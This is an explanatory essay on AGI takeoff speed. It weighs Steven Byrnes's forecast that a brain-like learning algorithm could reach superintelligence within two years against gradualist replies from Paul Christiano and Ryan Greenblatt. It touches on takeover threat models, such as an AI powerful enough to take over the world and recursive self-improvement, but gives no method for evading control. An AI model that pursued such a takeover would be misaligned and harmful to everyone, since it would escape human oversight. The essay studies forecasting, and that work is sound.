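# Could brain-like AGI arrive suddenly once the cortex's learning algorithm is understood?

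## What the forecast claims and the background it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can work out how to do almost anything a capable human can, including tasks nobody prepared it for. Many researchers expect it to grow out of large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn mainly by predicting human text. A smaller group looks to neuroscience instead. They think the cortex, the outer layer of the human brain, uses some general procedure to learn from experience, and that whoever works out that procedure could build a machine that learns as people do, and soon afterwards one that learns far better.

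Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, gives a detailed version of the forecast. Byrnes is a physicist who now works on AI safety, and he hopes this happens late. In his account, somebody finds the cortex's learning algorithm or reinvents something equivalent. For a while, LLMs do better than the resulting programs at everything, and hardly anyone outside a small field pays attention. Then one version does something impressive. Byrnes expects superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially all domains, to follow within two years, after perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, on hardware comparable to a single gaming graphics card.

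Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from limited usefulness to superintelligence. It is abrupt if it lasts months or less and gradual if it lasts many years, so the upper end of Byrnes's range is a borderline case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, used to describe a similar scenario in which a small team's AI quickly became much more capable by improving its own design, a process called recursive self-improvement. Byrnes thinks that might happen too, but his forecast does not depend on it. He argues that an AI able to do excellent AI research would already have the general competence that people are arguing about.

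Byrnes counts the time to superintelligence from when the new kind of AI first does something that makes people see it as a path to AGI, such as helping with AI research or opening a large new commercial use. He excludes the years or decades of obscure work before that. When a critic objected that brain-like AI will surely work badly before it works well, Byrnes agreed, but answered that "badly" will mean worse than LLMs, so few people will notice. Slow early progress therefore cannot refute his forecast. The forecast would be wrong if a brain-like system did valuable things that LLMs can't do and then remained short of superintelligence for ten years.

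### The cortex and its learning algorithm

The human cortex is a thin, folded sheet of neurons that perception, language, planning and reasoning all depend on. It consists of about 100 million small, repeating vertical units, each with roughly six layers that differ in their neuron types and connections. Some neuroscientists consider such a unit the cortex's basic building block and call it a cortical column. The pattern varies across the cortex. Some evolutionarily older parts have only three layers, the primary visual cortex of primates has more than six, and a 2016 map divides the sheet into 180 distinguishable areas.

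A learning algorithm is a procedure that turns experience into skill, and it is distinct from the skill itself. One programmer, replying to Byrnes, estimated that he could write a complete reinforcement-learning procedure in 500 lines of code. The AI networks that such procedures train today contain billions of numbers that no programmer chose and that researchers struggle to understand. If the cortex works the same way, most of the brain's detail is the product of learning, and researchers need to discover the much shorter procedure that produced it.

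Byrnes's *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026) lists four innate ingredients of the cortex: rules for changing the connections between neurons, rules for what signal to send at a given moment, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as how fast each area learns. Everything else has to come from experience, so the cortex is useless at first, much as the ability to recall memories is useless to an animal that has none yet. Byrnes extends this to more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The remainder, chiefly the brainstem and hypothalamus, works from birth and steers the learning parts with drives and reflexes. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* revisits its writer's 2016 proposal that evolution equipped the brain with many specific training goals for different parts of the cortex, and finds Byrnes's division illuminating. Someone building a brain-like AGI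 would therefore need a substitute for the drives as well as the cortical algorithm, because otherwise the system would have no goal to guide its learning.

Brain-like AGI, in this sense, is AGI that works by the same learning and decision principles as the human brain, whether its makers copied those principles from biology or discovered them independently. It differs from a neuron-by-neuron brain simulation, for which engineers would have to record one person's connections in enormous detail and reproduce them in a computer. The simulation would have that person's memories and habits, and engineers could in theory build it without understanding why it worked. To build a brain-like AGI, they would need that understanding but not the recording. They would write the learning procedure as ordinary code in whatever form suits computer chips, then let it learn from random initial connections,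 with no knowledge at the start.

Nobody today knows a learning algorithm that can do what the cortex does. Dozens of theories try to explain what each of its six or so layers contributes, but as Byrnes points out, they contradict one another, and the simulations that some have yielded are toy models without practical use. A complete and correct theory would be recognizable because someone could program it and watch it learn to see, talk and reason. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) reports that the startup Flourish raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion to reverse-engineer real neurons. InternetUA's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим* (2026), which relays a report from Wired, describes a team of more than 20 specialists looking for the basic algorithms of intelligence in cortical columns, and gives 7 to 10 years as the horizon for a full analogue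 of the human brain. Plans on this scale suggest that the company does not yet have such an algorithm.

### Learning from text and learning from nothing

An LLM begins as a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, with random values. In the first training stage, pretraining, the network processes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training software then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more likely. If the network gave that token probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, and training reduces the average error over trillions of tokens. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the network learns the same way from example answers to the kinds of request it will receive. Both stages are imitation learning, in which the model comes to write what people tend to write in the same situation. In the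 last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, often math problems or pieces of code, a program checks the results, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely.

Researchers disagree about how much that last stage contributes. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* repeats a 2016 image from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, in which learning from raw data is the cake, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry on top. Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, agrees and measures each contribution in bits, with one bit for every doubling of the chance of success at a task. If, for example, random output would succeed once in 10^100 tries, imitation raised the chance to one in a thousand, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 90%, imitation would have supplied log₂(10^97), or about 322 bits,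 and reinforcement learning log₂(900), or about 10.

The numbers are invented, and readers fairly objected that bits do not measure importance. The few bits that come from reinforcement learning may be the ones that govern how a model reasons and what it pursues. Byrnes largely accepted this. He grants that the step from 0.1% to 90% matters hugely in practice, and he changed one of his headings to refer to information instead of capability. *RL in Name Only* (2025) separately argues that the usual way of setting up reinforcement learning for LLMs reduces it to a degenerate case that hardly needs the full machinery. These objections do not change the point that matters for the forecast, which is that reinforcement learning in today's LLMs starts from a network already full of human knowledge.

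AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and go, started with the rules and no human games. Its network began with random weights, so at first it played nonsense against itself. Before each move it searched through possible continuations and found somewhat better moves than the network's first guess. Training then shifted the network towards the moves the search had favoured and towards better predictions of who would win. The improved network made the next round of search better, and the cycle repeated. Byrnes puts the training runs at 72 hours, by the end of which the program had surpassed what chess and go players had worked out over centuries. Games are an especially favourable case for this method, because they supply an exact score and the program can fail any number of times without loss. A critic of Byrnes notes that in most other fields a failed experiment uses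 up resources.

Byrnes thinks the brain is much more like AlphaZero than like an LLM. He accepts that people learn from one another, but he thinks they do it differently from LLMs. An LLM trained on a baffling remark becomes more likely to produce that remark in similar contexts. If Alice hears Bob make such a remark, she says "huh?" and tries to understand it. She may well usefully learn to predict what Bob would say, but she does not start saying it herself. Byrnes's other example is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without a grammatical language to copy. An LLM whose training data contained no grammatical language would never produce any.

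This contrast is why the forecast predicts a sudden arrival. An imitator becomes useful early because it learns from existing human knowledge, but its progress may slow as it nears the limits of what people have written. A learner that starts from nothing is useless for a long time. By the time it can hold a conversation or do original work, it has learned to do so by its own methods, and Byrnes sees no reason why those methods should stop working at the human level. Critics doubt that anyone would build a purely brain-like learner when they could also train it on human text and get something useful sooner. Such a hybrid would make visible progress early, and the forecast is alarming because that progress would be missing.

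### Four claims in one forecast

The forecast bundles together four claims that do not stand or fall together:

- The cortex has a general learning algorithm, and it is simple enough for people to understand and write down.
- Somebody will find it, or an equivalent.
- It needs little computing power, for training as well as for use.
- Little work separates the first impressive version from superintelligence.

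A person can believe that a simple algorithm exists and still doubt that anyone will find it soon. One reply to *Foom & Doom 1* points out that neuroscience is an old field and has not found it yet. Byrnes gives "probably 5 to 25 years" and does not rule out longer. It is also possible that much of the discovery has already been made. Another reply cites Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, for the view that existing neural networks have already revealed much of how the cortex works. If so, the cortex may well run a simple and general algorithm, but the world has already been seeing its consequences for a decade.

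A reader could also accept only part of the claim that brain-like AGI will need little hardware. The finished algorithm may run on one graphics card while the first crude version needs a warehouse full of them, in which case the companies with the largest data centres would get there first and everybody would see them do it. The speed of arrival also depends on how long the algorithm takes to refine. If it ran on modest hardware but took twenty years to refine, thousands of small groups would make slow, visible improvements. There would be a sudden jump inside a handful of firms if it needed huge data centres but only months of refinement.

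The forecast depends mostly on the last claim, that little further work would be needed. Byrnes's main reason for expecting this is that intelligence has a simple core, but simplicity does not establish the claim. His critics reply that a guide of some thirty pages could convey the core of how modern LLMs work, yet getting from that core to present systems took years of research. One of them imagines about 20 separate innovations in the brain's design (he made the number up), each hard to find and each making a machine somewhat smarter. An AI with half of them might be useful but still far from superintelligence. So even if the cortex is simple by the standards of biology, progress could still be slow.

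People fall into four camps on this question, with some overlap, since someone can expect LLMs to reach superintelligence first and also expect any successor to arrive slowly. The abrupt camp, represented here mainly by Byrnes, expects a brain-like algorithm to go from obscurity to superintelligence in two years or less. The gradual camp, which includes the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt, expects any new kind of AI to pass through weaker, more expensive but already useful versions first. The LLMs-first camp expects LLMs to develop into superintelligence by a fairly continuous path, and Byrnes places more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance in it. The no-single-algorithm camp, which includes evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, holds that evolution built specialised modules into the mind,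 so the cortex has no single general algorithm to find.

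## The case for a sudden arrival

Byrnes argues that because ordinary human brains learn to see, talk, reason and run companies, a procedure that can learn those things is possible, even though nobody has written it down. In *Foom & Doom 1* he calls it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and argues that LLMs lack it. He thinks AI companies compensate with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering labour, and that forecasters extrapolate from those amounts when they conclude that superintelligence must be very expensive.

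His evidence that the core is simple is that the cortex is largely uniform. He also has an argument about the whole brain for readers who doubt that one learning procedure runs all of the cortex. The instructions for growing a brain have to fit into the human genome, which is small, and evolution had little time to rewrite them after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split. Yet people with that one unmodified brain design invented farming, science, computers and rockets. None of these is obviously connected to life on the African savannah, so humans are unlikely to have evolved a separate talent for each.

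The genome argument limits how long the recipe can be, but a short recipe may still be hard to find. One reader of the essay estimated that the part of the genome that codes for the brain is about a megabyte, but said people might still need a long time to reverse-engineer it.

### One design for every job

Byrnes's test for AGI is whether an AI could write a business plan, found the company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human intervention. When he wrote in 2025, AI could do parts of such a project, but people had to assign the parts and keep the whole on course. He compares this to an imagined world in which humans can do parts of running a company but need angels to keep stepping in and assigning the next task. Real humans don't need that help, and he expects that AGI won't either.

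Byrnes thinks nobody will have to do research and development to fit brain-like AGI to each new use, and that even people who take AGI seriously underrate this. An economist who regards AI as a normal technology expects people to do that work, for instance to fit AI into a particular industrial design workflow. Someone who expects LLMs to become AGI thinks AIs will eventually do it themselves. Byrnes's comparison is with humans. The world contains eight billion copies of roughly one brain design, and a person who wants to do industrial design learns it. Someone who sits down at the controls of an unfamiliar robot gets much better within a few hours, without any change to that design.

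He develops this further in *Response to Blake Richards*, a reply to a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University. Richards agrees with him that the cortex runs a learning algorithm and that a machine could be as general as a human. But Richards doubts that any one system will fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about a grandmother's latest visit. Richards cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no learning algorithm outperforms all others across every possible task. He grants that the theorem covers many bizarre tasks nobody cares about, so his doubt about useful tasks rests on intuition.

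Byrnes answers that Richards is picturing the wrong kind of machine. An AGI that had to fold proteins would download AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, or, if AlphaFold did not exist, read the biology and try to invent it. Byrnes imagines giving the young John von Neumann, an unusually versatile mathematician, thirty years, a computing cluster and the relevant literature. Von Neumann might well have built a protein-folding program, a robot traffic guard or a chemical factory. Folding proteins and directing traffic have almost nothing in common, but working out what kind of system would do each job and then building it takes much the same skill.

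One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* saw no real disagreement here, because if AIs can do the development work for a new job quickly and cheaply, it hardly matters whether that work is called development or learning. Byrnes replied with the example of running a restaurant. People who expect LLMs to manage this tend to describe projects that collect emails and files from successful restaurateurs as training data, or that build a simulated restaurant to practise in. Human owners don't learn the trade that way, and the data may be slow to gather, expensive or nonexistent. He conceded that the difference wouldn't matter for takeoff speed if such projects were always quick, cheap and possible. If they aren't, LLMs will spread through the economy one job at a time, while a system with the general skill of learning new jobs would become competent at nearly everything at about the same time.

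### Why nobody has found it yet

Byrnes thinks a gap in understanding may be holding up the next kind of AI, much as one held up the nuclear chain reaction, which physicists could not have produced much earlier because they did not yet understand the nucleus. A sceptic might object that if such a powerful method existed, somebody would have found it already, given the money on offer. Byrnes attributes this style of objection to Christiano and concedes that history supports it, since technologies with huge profit potential rarely stay undiscovered for years and then suddenly work. He names a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a redesigned baseball bat that appeared in 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

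Suitcases are a weak comparison, since nobody spent billions of dollars trying to work out how to move them. The Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, is closer, because mathematicians have not proved it despite the promise of a million dollars and lasting fame. The proof might be long and intricate, but Byrnes points out that many proofs look elegant once someone has found them. He also cites the theory of cause and effect in statistics, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others developed a simple framework. These cases make it believable that a simple idea could stay hidden from many able people, but they aren't evidence of how fast progress would be after someone found it.

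### Most of the climb comes first

Byrnes's argument relies on the difference between imitation and learning from nothing. To count as relevant to AGI in his sense, a brain-like learner must use language and do intellectual work that LLMs can't, and it has to learn to do this without human examples to imitate. He has looked for obstacles that might stop such a system between that point and superintelligence, and every one he can think of would have stopped it earlier. For instance, a system that couldn't notice and correct its own mistaken ideas would never have become good enough to attract attention.

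His analogy is AlphaZero, which needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond any human. The analogy shows what happens when a finished algorithm keeps training. It is weaker evidence about research, since the algorithm itself might need years of improvement between its first useful version and its best one. Critics add that earlier chess and Go programs took many years to progress through the range of human skill.

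Another objection is that evolution works in small steps and keeps only changes that help. If the brain's algorithm evolved that way, each part must have been useful when it appeared, so researchers who rediscover the parts should see gradual gains too. A reader defending Byrnes replied with an analogy to the steam engine. Engineers developed the modern engine step by step from cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Brain researchers are also copying a finished design, in whatever order their instruments allow, so they may not get the working intermediate versions that evolution did.

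Byrnes replies that partial versions don't meet his threshold unless they do something LLMs can't. Part of the jump he predicts therefore comes from how capable LLMs already are. The better LLMs get, the closer a new kind of AI must be to superintelligence before anyone has reason to prefer it, and the more abrupt its arrival will look. Without LLMs, a brain-like system would have seemed astonishing much earlier in its development.

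### What lies above human level

A system that matched a capable person could improve in ways that people can't. Byrnes lists more neurons, more speed, better motivation (curiosity about ideas in place of status and gossip) and more of whatever separates geniuses from everyone else. Copies of the system could also each study a different part of a subject, then merge what they had learned into one network.

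*Response to Blake Richards* estimates that silicon chips switch about 10 million times faster than neurons. Even if programmers were 100,000 times worse than the brain at spreading the work across many units in parallel, the machine would still think 100 times faster than a person. Size is a separate advantage, because a person's limited number of cortical neurons restricts how complex an idea can fit in working memory at once. More complex ideas have to be examined in chunks, one after another, and connections between chunks get lost. Byrnes imagines a cortex-like algorithm with 100 times as many neurons, but he considers this more speculative than speed and copying, which he thinks would be enough for superintelligence on their own.

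Byrnes expects Christiano to answer that developers would use these advantages early. A mediocre algorithm with extra speed, size and copies might do useful work long before anyone had matched the brain, and progress would then look smooth. Byrnes replies that smooth progress needs a bottleneck that takes a long time to remove, which rules out any ingredient that is easy to add. The bottleneck would have to let the system do impressive things yet keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't see what it could be. Gradualists have since suggested that it could be the time needed to make a wasteful first version efficient.

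He also expects the neuroscience literature to help. Researchers have published something like 100,000 papers on the details of how the brain works, but they have no agreed theory of which details matter. He thinks that once they had the broad outline, they could go back to those papers whenever they got stuck and quickly add the brain's smaller tricks to their program. This is plausible for tricks that somebody has already measured. The papers would help less with tricks that nobody has looked for, and researchers have not yet been able to work out the outline from them.

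### Whether refinement is slow

Byrnes's forecast would fail if improving an AI method always took thousands of small discoveries over many years. The history of LLMs seems to suggest that it does. By one estimate, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train AI to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find where that factor came from. They ran small training experiments with and without the main innovations of the period and found that these explained less than a factor of 10. From the wider literature, they estimated that the innovations they had not tested contributed less than another factor of 10. That leaves a factor of more than 220 with no obvious source.

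Byrnes discussed their results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* in February 2026. He thinks much of the remainder comes from how the gains are counted. The Transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, replaced an older design in 2017 and 2018, and its advantage grows with the size of the model. Suppose it is *N* times more efficient than the old design at 2018 sizes and 10*N* times more efficient at 2025 sizes. A company that adopted it in 2018 and then only built bigger models would appear to have made a further tenfold algorithmic gain by 2025, even though its algorithm had not changed.

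By his own tally, better learning algorithms since the Transformer account for a factor of about 10 at most. One change, which sends each piece of text through only part of the network, gives perhaps 3. Five others that Gundlach and colleagues tested give less than 1.5 together, and he allows another 2 for whatever they left out. Together these multiply to about 9. He checked this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware might explain a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, engineering for particular chips 2.5 and better data 8, which multiply to 600.

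If this is right, researchers approach the limit of a given method fairly quickly, and most later gains come from elsewhere. Byrnes argues that brain-like AGI would hardly need better data, because it would not get its abilities from a training set. He also argues that it would need so little computing power that researchers could test each idea quickly. He linked the argument from *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026.

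He admits that he has never trained an LLM, that he wrote the analysis quickly, and that analogies like this one aren't strong evidence in either direction. He also allows in his tally that chip-level engineering might yield a factor of 20 over a careless first attempt, which could determine whether the first brain-like system needs one machine or a roomful of them. And his two reasons for exempting brain-like AGI, that it will need little data and little computation, are themselves part of the forecast, so the history of LLMs offers no reassurance to someone who doubts them.

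### The numbers

Byrnes presents the figures in his forecast as guesses, usually adding "I dunno." He estimates 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas by his reading *AI 2027*, a scenario in which LLM-based systems take over AI research, needs millions of person-years for the same progress. Even at the top of his range, the two estimates differ by a factor of more than 30,000.

His range for calendar time runs from zero to two years. It could be zero because a single training run might take a system past both the threshold of relevance and that of superintelligence, perhaps within the same week. This assumes that such a run takes weeks, rather than the decades a human childhood takes. A group with a large lead could go slowly and test as it went if it kept its algorithms secret, but he thinks this would realistically lengthen the transition by months at most.

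Byrnes describes the superintelligence at the end of those two years as a million very fast, closely linked and scaled-up copies of von Neumann. It would not know everything. If its training had not covered cryptocurrency, it might be unable to answer a question about it. It would then spend a day reading and experimenting, which at its speed would amount to months or years of study, and would end up understanding the subject better than any human expert.

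Byrnes doesn't expect anyone to sell an early version. Until shortly before superintelligence, the system would be worse than an LLM at anything customers want. The research would be cheap enough that developers would feel little pressure to earn money from it, and their engineers would do better to work on the many obvious improvements still to make than on a product. Developers might also hesitate for safety reasons, or on ethical grounds, since Byrnes thinks an AI that worked like a brain would have a good claim to be conscious. He doubts that developers would use it much even in-house before it became superintelligent.

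Superintelligence would therefore arrive in a world much like today's, but with better chips and with LLMs that everyone takes for granted. An early brain-like system might be making money in a niche such as robotics. Christiano, by contrast, has predicted that the world economy will double over a full four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. If Byrnes is right, that four-year doubling might never happen.

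### A jump without self-improvement

Yudkowsky's older scenario relied on recursive self-improvement. He thought human brains were extremely inefficient, and human institutions even more so, and therefore expected that an AI would soon do AI research far better than people could. Byrnes thinks general competence comes first, and he expects self-improvement at most to shorten the end of an already short transition.

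A relation from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) helps to separate these positions:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that people and machines put into improving the AI. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. The rate of improvement is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, so a fast takeoff needs high optimisation power or low recalcitrance.

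Yudkowsky's scenario depends on growth in the numerator, optimisation power. In the simplest case, the AI does its own research, so optimisation power grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and intelligence grows at a constant rate. A runaway is therefore possible only if each gain doesn't make the next too much harder.

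*AI 2027* also relies on growth in the numerator. In its scenario, recalcitrance is high and rises steeply, but the labour of AI researchers, most of them machines, rises faster. The scenario needs the machines because a million person-years of work would occupy 10,000 human researchers for a century. By contrast, thirty person-years, the top of Byrnes's range, would occupy fifteen people for two years if the work divided evenly among them.

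Byrnes's argument depends on the denominator, recalcitrance. He expects it to be very low from the first impressive result to superintelligence, so a handful of people working at an ordinary pace could cross that range. To refute him, a critic has to show that the last stage is hard, not just that AI is bad at AI research. Byrnes thinks that stage is easy because he believes intelligence has a simple core and he couldn't find a bottleneck.

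### What he leaves open

Byrnes says in *Foom & Doom 1* that he won't defend two premises of his forecast, that LLMs will never reach superintelligence and that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system. He bases his hardware estimate on his opinions about which computations the brain performs. He has also declined to describe publicly the learning mechanism he has in mind, because he thinks the world isn't ready for the AI it would make possible. This is consistent with his hope that the discovery comes late, but it means outsiders can't check what may be the strongest part of his case. One reader complained that the claims with some support were fairly uncontroversial, and that only Byrnes's intuition backed the controversial ones.

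Others hold parts of this view. Yudkowsky long expected AGI to come from a small group, and Christiano has cited this expectation as evidence against his judgement. Richards accepts the claim about the cortex's learning algorithm but thinks superintelligence this century is unlikely enough that misuse of much simpler AI is the greater worry. Several commenters found the essay obviously right, including one who had stopped thinking about routes to AGI other than LLMs because they dominated discussion. A critic who argued for a slower transition still gave about a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, a sudden advance will produce a jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress. He thought people in AI safety somewhat underrated that possibility. He gave only about 3% to the most extreme version, in which a small team with little hardware goes from an unimpressive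 system to superintelligence in under two weeks.

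## The case for a gradual arrival

Paul Christiano made the best-known argument for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He argues that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, so somebody will probably build a slightly less intelligent AI before anybody builds an extremely intelligent one. He adds that the slightly less intelligent AI would change the world almost as much, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. If he is right on both counts, superintelligence will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already transformed. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore mean growth of about 19% a year for four years, compared with the ordinary rate of about 3%.

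Suppose a company could raise a certain sum to train an AI powerful enough to take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been profitable for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could merely transform the economy, because that AI would have earned enormous profits over those six months. So investors fund a technology once it works somewhat, and by the time it works well, competitors have already made the easy improvements.

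In a written debate on this question (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, as an example of a sudden jump. Christiano replied that such jumps happen when a field moves from programs that one person writes to programs that a large lab builds. A single programmer did most of the work on Zen, one of the stronger Go programs before AlphaGo, and Christiano thought the jump was still only a few years of progress. He expects far more money to go into AI that matters economically. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending went from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

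Yudkowsky and Christiano later discussed whether a small secret could be very valuable. Christiano thinks that valuable products usually need many ingredients, and that the more people have searched a field, the more ingredients the next big improvement will take. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives him some support, since it finds a low base rate of large technological jumps.

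Yudkowsky accepts that every invention has precursors, but denies that a precursor's effects must be proportional to how close it is to the finished invention. His example is a nuclear reactor, where the multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. At 0.999 the reaction dies away, and at 1.001 it grows. An hour before the first reactor worked, it almost worked, but was of little use to anyone. He also points to chimpanzees, which by his reckoning have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but have made no comparable progress toward reaching the Moon.

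Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI designers will aim for it and accept higher costs or slower systems to get general ability as early as possible. Yudkowsky replies that evolution still found a small design change that brought a huge gain in generality, so such changes exist for engineers to find. They can both be right. The chimpanzee case shows that a small change can raise ability steeply, but not how steep the rise will look to engineers who measure usefulness at every step and spend heavily on whatever half works.

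### A weak version on a large cluster

Christiano's argument is about the leading edge of a heavily funded field, and brain-like learning is a small field. By his rule, things people have spent little on are easier to improve. He also allows that a newcomer can win by a wide margin if its technology improves faster than the incumbent's. How big the jump looks then depends on when people switch, and he bets that they will switch while the newcomer is still slightly worse. Byrnes expects almost nobody to switch that early, because he thinks LLMs will be better at anything customers want.

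Ryan Greenblatt addressed this gap in a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks Byrnes answered the weak objection that somebody would already have found a better kind of AI, but not the stronger objection that people will have an inefficient version of the new method before an efficient one, and that enough computing power can make up for the inefficiency. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, somebody will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

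He estimates that the transition will take between six months and a few years, depending on where one starts counting, with some chance that it takes about a decade. This does not require LLMs to reach superintelligence. He also gives less than even odds that the next kind of AI will be brain-like, even if it is very different from LLMs.

Greenblatt expects developers to get useful results sooner by combining the new method with what they already have. They could add a brain-like component to an LLM or train a brain-like network on human text, using perhaps 10^26 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) for the imitation stage alone.

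Byrnes doubts that this would work. He thinks people learn from one another by prediction, not by copying, and that a module in Alice's brain that made her reflexively repeat Bob's remarks would hinder her understanding. He is also sceptical about adding parts of the brain's design to LLMs, because he believes the cortex is the part that matters and that LLM researchers already know the other useful ingredients, such as learning from errors in predicted reward.

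Greenblatt replies that imitation in LLMs does more than produce reflexes. Training on a random collection of other people's code makes an LLM better at many tasks that have little to do with that code. He thinks people also absorb skills from others without noticing, though from much less data. It doesn't matter to him whether this is called imitation or prediction, as long as human data carries the system smoothly through the human range of ability. Developers only have to find some use for that data, even if they don't feed it to the brain's own algorithm.

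Byrnes's second defence is that a hybrid no better than an LLM, even after mixing in imitation, falls short of the threshold at which his forecast begins. This doesn't address the kind of hybrid Greenblatt has in mind, which would be somewhat better than LLMs at research and very expensive to run.

### Go in standard deviations

Greenblatt also put numbers on Byrnes's comparison with AlphaZero. He measures skill in standard deviations above the median player. Among 100,000 to a million players, the best human is at about 4.5. He puts a skilled player at 2 and a strongly superhuman program at 7.5, so a program must gain 5.5 standard deviations to go from skilled to strongly superhuman.

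He estimates that programs of this type gain 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in training computation. If *s* is that gain, the extra computation for the climb is

10^(5.5/*s*)

This is about 24 times as much computation with *s* = 4 and about 560 times as much with *s* = 2. Greenblatt's own rounded range is 30 to 300 times, which he describes as very small in some ways and not that small in others.

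The steeper rate comes from one training run of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. Between hours 15 and 40, its rating rose from about 2,400, roughly that of the thousandth-best human, to about 4,000, somewhat above the best human's. Using slightly less than three times the computation thus improved its play by perhaps 1.9 standard deviations, or about 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in computation.

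Greenblatt thinks the curve exaggerates the speed. Training software usually makes smaller adjustments near the end of a run, which produces a late burst of improvement, and the network in this run was smaller than it should have been. A larger version that trained for longer apparently needed more computation to reach the same ratings. He also guesses that the original AlphaGo, which began by imitating human games, moved through the human range much more slowly.

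For AI that matches top human experts, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in computation. If that rate held over the whole range, the full gain would take about 38,000 times as much computation, so the result depends heavily on a rate that nobody has measured for brain-like AI.

Go can be used as evidence for either side because Byrnes measures how long a single training run took, while gradualists measure how long the research took. Go programs that searched through possible moves played passably by 2009, and about eight years later a program played far better than any human. The same progress in chess took around forty years, starting in the mid-1960s.

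Byrnes compared LLMs to the older Go programs and the next kind of AI to AlphaGo, while warning that the analogy was imperfect. Greenblatt pointed out that, if the analogy held, LLMs would automate a substantial share of human work first, and the new method would then need a year or two and vast computing resources to beat the best people, far more than a small team with one machine would have.

How hard a 300-fold increase is to achieve also depends on the starting point. If the first competent system trains on one graphics card, a 300-fold increase means 300 cards, which thousands of organisations could buy. If it needs 100,000 chips, the increase means 30 million, which companies would first have to manufacture and find the electricity to run.

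### A candidate for the bottleneck

When Byrnes challenged gradualists to name a bottleneck, Greenblatt proposed computational efficiency. He imagines a first system that needs 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts, though it is already better than people at some specific tasks. Its developers could close the gap by improving the algorithm or using more chips. Moving to the data centres that now train LLMs would be fairly quick, but once those were full, progress would depend on how fast the world could make more chips.

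The history of LLMs gives a rough idea of how long a 1,000-fold improvement might take. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a 1,000-fold improvement would take between six and seven years. At the 30% a year that Byrnes attributes to better learning algorithms alone, it would take about 26 years.

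Byrnes instead takes the low figure as a sign that researchers quickly get close to the best a method can do. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* contrasts this view, which he loosely associates with Christiano, his opponent on takeoff, with the view that thousands of person-years of small discoveries add up to orders of magnitude of improvement. If Byrnes's view is right, a brain-like system would not stay 1,000 times worse than its best version for long. He also expects researchers to make their programs run efficiently on ordinary chips while the programs are still toys, as some researchers already do.

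Byrnes's own figures leave room for Greenblatt's argument, however. He allows for a factor of 10 from better learning algorithms and a factor of 20 from chip-level engineering. Together these make 200, a large part of the factor of 1,000 that Greenblatt needs. How fast a team could achieve these gains remains in dispute. Byrnes thinks it would be fast, because each experiment would require few resources.

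Figures from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, support a gradual arrival. He wrote in 2025 that LLM training was becoming perhaps four times more efficient each year. He also wrote that every leading company regularly finds improvements, many of which raise efficiency by a factor of about 1.2, some by 2 and a few by 10. At a fourfold gain each year, a 1,000-fold gain takes about five years.

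Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company keeps its chips busy 60% of the time, buys more chips, drops to 40% because the larger number is harder to coordinate, and then works its way back to 60%. That recovery is a real 1.5-fold improvement, but anyone who has already counted the extra chips in full would count it twice by adding it. Much of the evidence is also secret. When Byrnes asked Greenblatt for a list of what had improved since 2019, Greenblatt answered that most of it was proprietary and that nobody outside the companies understood it well.

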